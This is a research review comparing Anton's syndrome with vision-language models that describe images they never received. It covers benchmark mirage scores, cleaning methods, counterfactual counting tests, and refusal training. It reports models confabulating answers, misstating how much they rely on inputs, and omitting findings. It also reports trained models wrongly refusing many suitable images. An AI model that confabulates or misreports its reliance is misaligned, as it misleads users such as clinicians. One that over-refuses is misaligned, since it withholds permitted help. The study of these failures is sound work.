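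People can firmly deny even a partial loss of sight. *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a 69-year-old man who lost the upper half of his visual field after strokes on both sides and insisted that nothing was wrong with his sight. He is an exception to the prediction that people notice partial loss more easily than total loss. He reacted faster to a stimulus in the lower half when an identical one had appeared in the blind upper half, so his brain still processed some of what he could not see. Carota and colleagues suggest that this residual processing, together with damage to the right hemisphere, might be necessary for such denial.

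### Lost colour and eye disease

People can also lose colour vision without realising it. Michel and colleagues trace the first report to 1888, when Verrey described a patient who could not see colours on the right side and was unaware of this. Two later patients with partial colour loss accurately described how objects looked to them, calling them "washed out", but didn't recognise that their own vision had changed.

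The man described earlier who had lost all his colour vision became aware of the loss as colours returned over two months. Until then, his general knowledge had helped hide it. He knew that spinach is green, so he could have answered many everyday questions about colour correctly without seeing any.

Age-related macular degeneration damages the centre of the retina and can leave a blind spot, or scotoma, in the middle of a person's vision. In one study of 153 people with the disease, 56% were unaware of blind spots that affected their vision with both eyes open, some as large as 30 degrees across. Michel and colleagues also cite figures of 84% and 98% from other studies. At least one of these studies, a survey of older people in Korea, measured awareness of the disease rather than of blind spots, and someone with early macular degeneration may have no blind spot to notice. The same caution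 applies to the estimate that only half of people with the most common form of glaucoma know they have it.

*The Invisibility of Scotomas I* reports that patients with a blind spot in the centre of vision often describe distortions but do not notice a black patch. To illustrate how this might work, the researchers removed the centre of a street scene and joined up what surrounded it. This considerably distorted the roads and buildings, but it was hard to tell that anything was missing without the original for comparison. If patients' vision works similarly, they may register a mismatch but experience it as a bent line rather than a gap.

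Some people with a blind spot learn where it is by noticing things they used to miss. In *Training eye movements for visual search in individuals with macular degeneration*, a participant with a blind spot at the top right reported after training that he had noticed the share prices in that corner of his television screen for the first time.

### What models score without the images

Models can also hide a fault by answering from general knowledge. To measure how far this can take them, Asadi and colleagues defined a mirage score:

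mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

Unlike the mirage rate, the mirage score counts only correct answers. Asadi and colleagues calculated the score for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks. Each model averaged between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

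Part of any mirage score comes from guessing. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly with the images and guesses at random without them. Its guesses will be right half the time, so its mirage score will be 50/70, or 71%, even though the questions contain no clues to the answers. The score will also be high if a model is bad at interpreting the images, because then they add little to its accuracy.

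A high score without images therefore shows that a benchmark is a weak test of sight, but the model may still use the images when it has them. Similarly, a radiologist might suspect a tumour from a patient's history and still examine the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images.

### The text-only model and the radiologists

The text-only model mentioned earlier beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on questions about chest X-rays, without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions.

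The way these questions were written may explain the model's success. For *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote the questions and all the answer options from radiologists' written reports, without the images. If GPT-4o tended to phrase correct options differently from wrong ones, a model could learn the difference from 100,000 examples. The automatic checks on each question covered its format, subject matter and agreement with clinical guidelines, but not whether a model could answer it without the X-ray.

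The comparison with radiologists is also less impressive than it sounds. Pal and colleagues tested three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, on 200 cases, and the residents scored between 66% and 77%. If, as seems likely, Asadi and colleagues used these scores, the model beat trainees who, unlike it, had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source.

The result shows that a model can do well on this benchmark without being able to read an X-ray. It is weaker evidence about models that haven't had this special training. Ahmed and colleagues gave five general-purpose models 500 ReXVQA questions. The models averaged 74% with the X-rays and 61% without them, so the X-rays helped, but 61% is still far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

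### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for cleaning existing benchmarks. They first give every model under comparison the questions without the images. They then delete each question that at least one model answered correctly, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

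The table shows the models' accuracy before and after cleaning. The accuracies without images and the mirage scores are calculated from the published counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score | Accuracy with images after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 44% | 61.5% | 71% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 63.5% | 71% | 22.1% |
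| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 68.8% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 44% | 65.5% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 65.9% | 75% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 77.8% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76.0% | 63% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 68.0% | 73% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 81.0% | 55% | 72.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro's scores here are well below the 70% to 80% averages. They also conflict with the paper's statement that every model's accuracy without images was higher than its gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and gained 37 percentage points with them. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

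Lucky guesses account for many of the deleted questions. If three models guess independently on a question with five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With four options, it is 58%. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models and flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9% they would expect from guessing alone. So although cleaning removes three quarters of a benchmark, it doesn't follow that three quarters of the questions give away their answers.

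The accuracy after cleaning is also easy to misread, because cleaning keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. A model that repeated its earlier answers would score zero. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because of this selection.

On MMMU-Pro, however, the same selection provides good evidence that the models do use images. All three had failed every remaining question without the image, but answered between 67% and 73% correctly with it. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large change.

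### When the picture contradicts what is usual

Another way to test whether a model uses an image is to alter the image so that the usual answer is wrong. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) created 554 pairs of pictures that differed in the number of some feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They asked 16 models to count the feature. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the usual number. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures are based on majority votes among 25 people per picture, which hide individual mistakes.

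Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict this. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on those, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered pictures.

The models had made some use of the pictures. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the name of the subject in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", the results hardly changed. A model must therefore have recognised the parrot in the picture before giving the usual number for parrots. The man who knew that spinach is green also relied on prior knowledge, but he could not see its colour, whereas the model was given a picture that showed the extra ears.

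Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, such as an animal with three legs instead of four, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. An added tail is visible in the picture, but to detect a missing leg, a model has to compare the picture with how the animal normally looks. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised their accuracy only to 53.8%.

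*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones. However, the prompts made the test harder by reminding models of the usual fact before asking the question. Enlarged views of the relevant area helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but did little for several open models, or made them worse.

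### What models say about a missing input

A model might be able to report accurately how much it depends on an input, even if it doesn't always use that input well. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, September 2026) tested this by asking ten models about their own answers and then checking their replies.

The researchers used four tasks. In one, models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Two were mathematical problems given as both text and a picture, with the same information in each. The last had 55 questions about driving scenes, with six camera views divided into two sets of three.

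In the first part of the study, models received both inputs and stated what they would have answered from each one alone. If both answers matched the one they had just given, the researchers counted this as a claim that either input alone was enough. They then checked the claim by running the model on each input separately. On a problem about the symmetry of mathematical functions, models made this claim in 92.6% of cases, and it was true in 80.9%. On a problem about the maximum flow through a network, they made it in 88.3% of cases, and it was true in 54.6%. The text and the picture contained the same information, but the models could not read both equally well. On the driving questions, models made the claim too rarely. They said either set of cameras was enough in 41.3% of cases, but it was true in 59.3%.

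In the second part, models received only one of the two inputs and predicted what they would answer if they had both. The researchers then supplied the missing input.

| Task | Answers that models predicted would change (median) | Answers that did change (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Network flow | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Function symmetry | 0% | 7.4% |

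In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, more answers changed than the model had predicted, and in the other two, none changed. The size of the gap between predicted and actual change depends partly on the method. Javadov and colleagues told the models in the prompt that repeating their current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When they removed this sentence for two models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. They also counted any difference in the list of genres as a change, but a looser rule lowered the measured change only from 70.1% to 62.9%.

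Models could also flag that they didn't have enough information. They rarely did so on the film task, flagging only 13.9% of the answers that later changed. When they did, the answer changed 77.6% of the time, not much more than the 70.1% expected from flagging films at random. Their flags were far more informative on the driving questions, where median precision was 100% and they caught 58.6% of the changes.

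The prompt had told these models that another input existed, so unlike a model that describes a missing photograph, they did not need an error signal to detect its absence. They underestimated how much the missing input mattered, so telling a model that something is missing may not be enough to make it suitably cautious.

### The star on the X-ray

A model can also leave out something it would otherwise have reported. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, added a yellow star or a faint disc to the left or right side of 12 chest images, making 48 test pictures. Shin gave each picture to four models and told them either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected.

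When asked to describe everything, the models reported the star in 79% to 96% of the pictures. When asked to count ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 50% of the pictures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. The models reported objects less often in pictures that had none, so they were not simply inventing them when asked an open question, although GPT-4o still had a false alarm rate of 36%. Two of the 12 images turned out not to be X-rays and two pairs were duplicates, but correcting for this did not change the direction of the results.

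Shin compares this with inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task fail to notice something in plain view. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules did not report a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan, though many of them had looked straight at it.

The simplest objection is that nobody had asked the models about stars. Shin replies that an instruction also causes the omission in people. But a person who misses the gorilla is surprised to learn it was there, whereas a model may have detected the star and left it out as irrelevant. A related test with written radiology cases supports this reading, because models were most likely to omit a dangerous finding when their answers were shortest. Shin also thinks the mechanism probably differs from the human one, because these models don't have the same limited capacity for attention.

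Researchers could ask the model about unexpected objects right after it counts the ribs. But a correct answer would be hard to interpret, because the model can process the picture again, while a person must rely on memory. A correct count also doesn't prove that the model examined the ribs, because people normally have 12 pairs, the number given in one reply that Shin quotes.

This kind of inattention differs from Anton's syndrome because the input is intact and the output contains no false claims about it. An omission can still do harm, because a doctor who asks a model only about a nodule may assume the rest of the image is normal if the answer mentions nothing else.

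### Right answers that hide the fault

When a patient calls a pen a fish, anyone in the room can tell that something is wrong. A model's unsupported answers are harder to notice because they are often right. GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without the images, and an accuracy score counts those answers as successes.

Much of this contrast comes from the questions. Doctors ask patients to count raised fingers or name the colour of the doctor's tie, and general knowledge can't supply the answers. Benchmark questions often have a likely answer that a model can guess without the image, but a model asked to read the number plate in a missing photograph has almost no chance of being right. People can also pass one kind of test and fail the other. The man who had lost his colour vision could name the colour of spinach but called the coloured objects in front of him greyish.

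A useful test for a model is therefore like a doctor asking a patient how many fingers she is holding up. The answer should vary from one image to the next, and the question shouldn't reveal it. Passing once is not enough, because a model may read a number printed in the corner of an X-ray and still base its diagnosis on the wording of the question. That diagnosis will often be right for typical patients, so the fault will show only when a patient's X-ray is unusual.

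## What happens when the missing signal is restored

If patients deny their blindness because they lack an error signal, they should become aware of the blindness when the signal returns or someone else supplies it. The evidence from patients comes from observing their recovery and from showing them what they cannot do. With models, researchers can add unsuitable images to the training data and measure what changes.

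### Awareness that returns with sight

Michel and colleagues cite several patients who became aware of their blindness when part of their vision returned. One is the woman with multiple sclerosis whom Kim and colleagues described in 2017, although accounts of her recovery differ. Another, whom Cao and colleagues described in 2020, had damage to the fibres that carry signals to the visual cortex.

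*Transient Visual Anosognosia with Hypoxic Encephalopathy*, by Luo, Jasey and Hampton, describes a similar case. The patient lost his sight after his brain ran short of oxygen during neck surgery, and he denied his blindness and confabulated. He slowly gained insight into his condition while he regained the ability to perceive light, follow objects and name colours. The 61-year-old man in *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* acknowledged reduced vision after about a month, by which time he could identify objects held close to his face.

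If patients learned of their blindness only from mishaps, they should be most likely to notice it before any sight returns, because a totally blind person bumps into more things than someone who can make out shapes. Noticing it as sight returns makes more sense if noticing depends on a comparison, which requires some working visual cortex.

But awareness and sight may also improve together because both depend on the brain's general recovery. Swelling goes down, blood flow may return to tissue around a stroke, and confusion lifts. Luo and colleagues' patient was also taking fewer sedating drugs so that he would be more alert for therapy.

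Patients who regain some sight may describe it accurately without accepting that they were ever blind. The 61-year-old said he could see well when he could see almost nothing, and later said his vision was reduced when it was. His statements became more accurate partly because his sight had moved closer to what he claimed. The report doesn't record that he ever accepted having been blind. The man who went blind after radiotherapy regained his sight and still denied that he had lost it. Doctors could distinguish insight into current sight from insight into past blindness by asking recovering patients about their sight last week as well as today.

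Regaining some sight doesn't always make patients aware of their vision loss. Maddula and colleagues' patient may have begun to follow shadows at four weeks, but she still denied her vision loss during rehabilitation. To find out how closely awareness is tied to the return of sight, doctors would need to test vision, awareness and alertness at the same fixed intervals, including in patients whose sight never improves.

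### Showing patients what they cannot see

A doctor who demonstrates a patient's blindness gives the patient outside evidence that what they believe they see doesn't match what they can see. This is usually enough to convince people who have lost half of their visual field.

Correcting the patient often fails in Anton's syndrome, as it did with the 61-year-old and the watch. *Anton-Babinski Syndrome Diagnosed During Inpatient Rehabilitation*, a conference report by Micham and Lewno, describes the most thorough attempt at persuasion. Their patient, a 70-year-old man, had suffered strokes on both sides of the brain at different times. He did not react to threatening movements, find his way around his room or follow objects with his eyes, but he said his visual problems had resolved and he wanted to go home.

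The rehabilitation team explained the syndrome to the man and his family and demonstrated what he could not do. Neither he nor his family accepted the explanation, and the family took him home against medical advice. Six months later he still didn't recognise his loss of vision.

If these patients lacked only an internal error signal, a clear demonstration of their blindness should have made up for it. They still claimed to see, which suggests that something also went wrong at the level of belief. However, the demonstration didn't convince the man's family either, and they presumably had no brain damage. He could wash, eat and dress with only supervision, and Micham and Lewno remark that even physicians can miss complete cortical blindness in patients who appear to manage well. His failure to be convinced is therefore weak evidence that his ability to revise beliefs was damaged. He also reported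 perceiving light and movement from about three feet away, so his claim to see may have had some basis.

### Rehabilitation

Doctors have no established treatment for Anton's syndrome, so they treat the underlying illness and help patients cope with poor sight. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* summarises the few relevant studies. Eby and colleagues (2012) described a patient with a new stroke on the right side of the brain and an old one on the left, and pointed out that poor insight can stop patients from learning to compensate. For example, someone who believes they can see has little reason to learn to use a cane.

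Gaber (2010) followed a small group of people with cortical blindness. Those with some remaining sight made practical gains, while those with total blindness and severe cognitive or behavioural difficulties did worse. Han and colleagues (2025) reported that one patient with Anton's syndrome may have benefited from visual stimulation with a looming coloured disc.

None of this isolates the effect of an error signal. People can learn to manage at home without seeing much better. After 11 months, the 61-year-old ate, dressed and went into the garden without help, but he still had tunnel vision and sometimes bumped into things. His doctors couldn't tell how much of his improvement came from better sight, rehabilitation or knowing his own house.

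### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues designed a training method, TIDE, to correct the two weaknesses they identified in standard training. Its first stage teaches the model to distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones. The second teaches it to decline to answer when the image is unsuitable.

The theory behind the first stage begins with how much an image v raises the probability of the correct answer, compared with a blank image:

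A(v) = log p(answer | question, v) − log p(answer | question, blank image)

The loss then compares the right image with a set of K images that contains it and K − 1 wrong ones:

loss = −log [exp A(right image) / sum over all K images of exp A(image)]

A model that ignores the images gives all five the same score, so its loss is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the correct answer is four times as probable with the right image as with each of the four wrong ones, the right image's share of the total score is 4/(4 + 4), or one half, and the loss falls to 1 bit. Ahmed and colleagues prove that when the images add information about the answers, no model that ignores them can minimise both the standard loss and this one.

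The blank-image term is the same for every image in the set, so it cancels. The loss therefore doesn't train the model how to respond to a blank image, so the method needs a second stage.

In the first stage, Ahmed and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of the question with its representations of five candidate images, without reading any answer. This differs from the procedure in their proof. They trained a model with the original formula only as a diagnostic, and its mirage rate hardly changed.

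For the second stage, they took 3,000 questions and showed the model each one four times:

- with its own image, where the target was the correct answer;
- with a black image, where the target was a statement that the image was blank;
- with a wrong image from the same field, such as another chest X-ray;
- with a wrong image from a different field.

For both kinds of wrong image, the target was a statement that the image did not show what the question asked about. All four versions counted equally. This stage changed only small components added to the language model and left the visual encoder and projector unchanged.

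### Fewer mirages, more wrongful refusals

Ahmed and colleagues applied the method to ten models, some several times with different random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. They tested each on 1,000 new questions, again with four images per question. A judge model read a caption of the image supplied and did not count a reply as a mirage if it acknowledged the problem or described what a wrong image actually showed.

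The mirage rate fell in every configuration after training, from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. Comparison with human labels showed that the judge counted too many replies as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% with black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% with images from another field. It fell much less, from 37.5% to 24.4%, with wrong images from the same field.

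After training, the models also declined more questions they could have answered. Across those four runs, they wrongly refused 3.5% to 25.0% of suitable images, compared with 2.6% before training. A run of another model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but it wrongly refused 44.3% of suitable images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

The new behaviour carried over to MMStar, a benchmark that the training didn't use. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate there fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and its accuracy stayed about the same. The instruction to answer directly, which had doubled the original model's mirage rate, raised the trained model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

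### Which training examples mattered

Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples, using only the second stage, to find out what caused the improvement. The table shows mirage rates on 500 development questions, with wrongful refusals in the last column.

| Training examples | All unsuitable images | Black | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | Suitable images declined |
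|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Suitable images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Suitable and black | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Suitable and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Suitable images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

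The last row shows a test of general refusal training, in which the model learned to decline with the same words, but in response to questions that the accompanying image could not answer. It still produced mirages for 77.3% of unsuitable images. Learning to refuse is evidently not enough if the training doesn't link the refusal to the image. Randomly chosen wrong images worked about as well as especially confusing ones, and the model didn't need a different refusal for each fault.

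Training with only black images eliminated mirages for black images, but the model still answered 91.6% of questions paired with the wrong image. It had learned to detect blackness rather than a lack of evidence. Training with wrong images generalized better, reducing the mirage rate for black images to 21.8% even though the training included no black images. None of these tests omitted the image entirely.

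The contrast between right and wrong images contributed less than the theory suggests. The first stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6% when used alone. The second stage alone lowered the rate to 6.1%, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test it by itself on the other models.

### A new signal or a new response

For black images, training more likely taught the model to act on a signal it already had than gave it a new one. The encoder and projector didn't change in the second stage, so the language model received the same image tokens as before. Hong and Quan's probes had already separated black images from real ones almost perfectly in the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

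The result is less clear when the model receives the wrong image, because it has to compare the image with the question. Ahmed and colleagues blocked the original model's answers whenever a probe of its activations indicated an unsuitable image. This reduced mirages to 5.4% but also lost answers on 38.2% of suitable images. One of the trained models reached 6.0% and lost answers on 29.2%. The original activations therefore held much of the necessary information, but the probe may have combined facts about the image and the question that the model had never compared.

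The same model could also decline without training. When Ahmed and colleagues instructed it to decide first whether the image supported the question, its mirage rate dropped to 0.8%. But it also declined to answer for 71.4% of suitable images, so its refusals were less selective than after training.

Much of the variation between training runs seems to come from how readily the models refuse. Ahmed and colleagues lowered the probability that one run would start a refusal, which cut its wrongful refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised its mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. After they adjusted two runs to the same rate of wrongful refusals, the mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.1 before. Those two runs had learned to tell suitable images from unsuitable ones about equally well.

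The trained model also declined images with a fault that was not among the four kinds in its training. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred suitable images, the share it declined rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. It may have learned a more general test of whether an image contains enough evidence. Researchers could check whether this test was new by training a probe for mismatches on the original model and applying it unchanged to the trained one. If the probe still worked, and removing what it detected stopped the refusals, the training would have taught the model to use a signal it already had.

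### Preference training that made things worse

Hong and Quan tried twice to reduce invented answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. Both attempts failed.

In the first set of training pairs, the preferred reply was the model's reply to the real image, and the rejected reply was its reply to a black image. After training on 3,087 such pairs, the model invented answers for 99.7% of black images, up from 45.8%. Its accuracy with real images fell by one percentage point. Hong and Quan conclude that the model memorised the preferred text without learning to rely more on the image.

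The way they chose the training pairs suggests a simpler explanation. They used the rule from earlier versions of their paper, which wrongly classed many refusals as inventions. On their 1,000 evaluation questions, about two-thirds of the Qwen2.5-VL-7B replies that this rule selected were refusals. If the training pairs were similar, most of the rejected replies were correct refusals, and the training taught the model to avoid such refusals.

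The black image's average effect on the probability of the model saying that the image was black or unusable also rose, from 3.85 to 9.04 on Hong and Quan's scale, even though the model reported the fault less. The model may have registered the fault more strongly. But the score is the difference between the black image and real images, so it could also have risen because such statements became much less likely with real images.

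In the second attempt, Hong and Quan trained the model to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning over its original invented answers. Accuracy on complex questions rose by 24 percentage points, but accuracy on whether an object was present fell from 85.4% to 46.3%, because the model became too cautious on those questions. When given an unrelated picture, it also reported objects from the question 49.2% of the time, up from 15.1%.

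Hong and Quan suspect that training on a model's output changes which reply the model gives without changing how it uses the image. But Ahmed and colleagues' results show that such training can work when the examples pair unsuitable images with refusals. In Hong and Quan's first attempt, the preferred reply was an answer to a question about a real image, so the model had no refusal it could imitate.

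### Checks outside the model

A program can also compare a model's output with and without the image while the model is in use. Hong and Quan ranked answers by their scores for the effect of a black image and kept the better-scoring half. Accuracy on those answers was 4.7 percentage points higher on average than on the full set. It rose by 9.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but fell slightly for Pixtral-12B, the model that most often invented an answer after registering a black image. The questions all came with real images, so these results show that the scores can identify unreliable answers, but they don't show whether the scores can detect missing images.

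If no image arrives, the two outputs should be the same. A program could treat that as a warning, but it would be simpler to check whether the request contains an image file. Ordinary software can do this before the model runs, and can also detect an all-black image. In a radiology system where each request needs a scan, the program could refuse to continue without one. A general chat service would also have to recognise that a question such as "Is this mole dangerous?" refers to a picture.

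When a model is given another patient's X-ray, the hospital's records are a better safeguard than a file check, which doesn't detect the mix-up. Software can compare the patient's identity on the scan with the one in the request. Comparing the model's answers with and without the X-ray may not help, because the wrong image can change the answer as much as the right one.

Another option is a separate model that judges whether the image matches the question. Ahmed and colleagues used SigLIP to block Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers when the two didn't match. Mirages fell to 6.0%, but the filter also rejected 25.8% of suitable images. Although training achieved similar rates, the trained model correctly answered 45.4% of the questions with suitable images, compared with 38.4% for the filtered one, because a filter can't improve the answers it lets through.

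### Which faults are easiest to notice

Michel and colleagues predict that patients may notice a partial loss of sight sooner than a total one. Trained models seem to show the opposite pattern. In all 15 configurations, mirages were rarest with black images, more common with images from another field and most common with wrong images from the same field. A model can recognise a black image without considering the question, but another patient's X-ray looks much like the right one.

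Training produced this order. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the most mirages with black images, partly because the judge didn't penalise an accurate description of a wrong image.

The comparison with patients is loose, because a wrong image is complete and a black image is still input. Blurring is closer to partial loss of input, and the trained model declined more often as the blur increased. Models and patients may differ because the question gives a model an expectation of what the image should show, however bad the image is. In a patient, the damage may remove that expectation along with the sight.

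### Correcting a patient and correcting a model

The mirage tests score only a model's first reply, so they don't show whether it would withdraw its description if the user then said that no image had been sent, as a doctor might tell a patient that there is no exercise book. Several patients rejected such corrections, and Micham and Lewno's patient was still unaware of his loss of sight after six months.

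Even if a model withdrew its description, it might only be agreeing with the user. Hong and Quan cite earlier work in which vision-language models lost confidence under pressure from users. A fair test would therefore include conversations in which the model correctly described an image and the user then falsely said that none was sent. A model that withdrew its description whether or not there had been an image would be deferring to the user. If it withdrew only descriptions of images it had never received, it would have to be using information about whether an image was present, which it had failed to report the first time.
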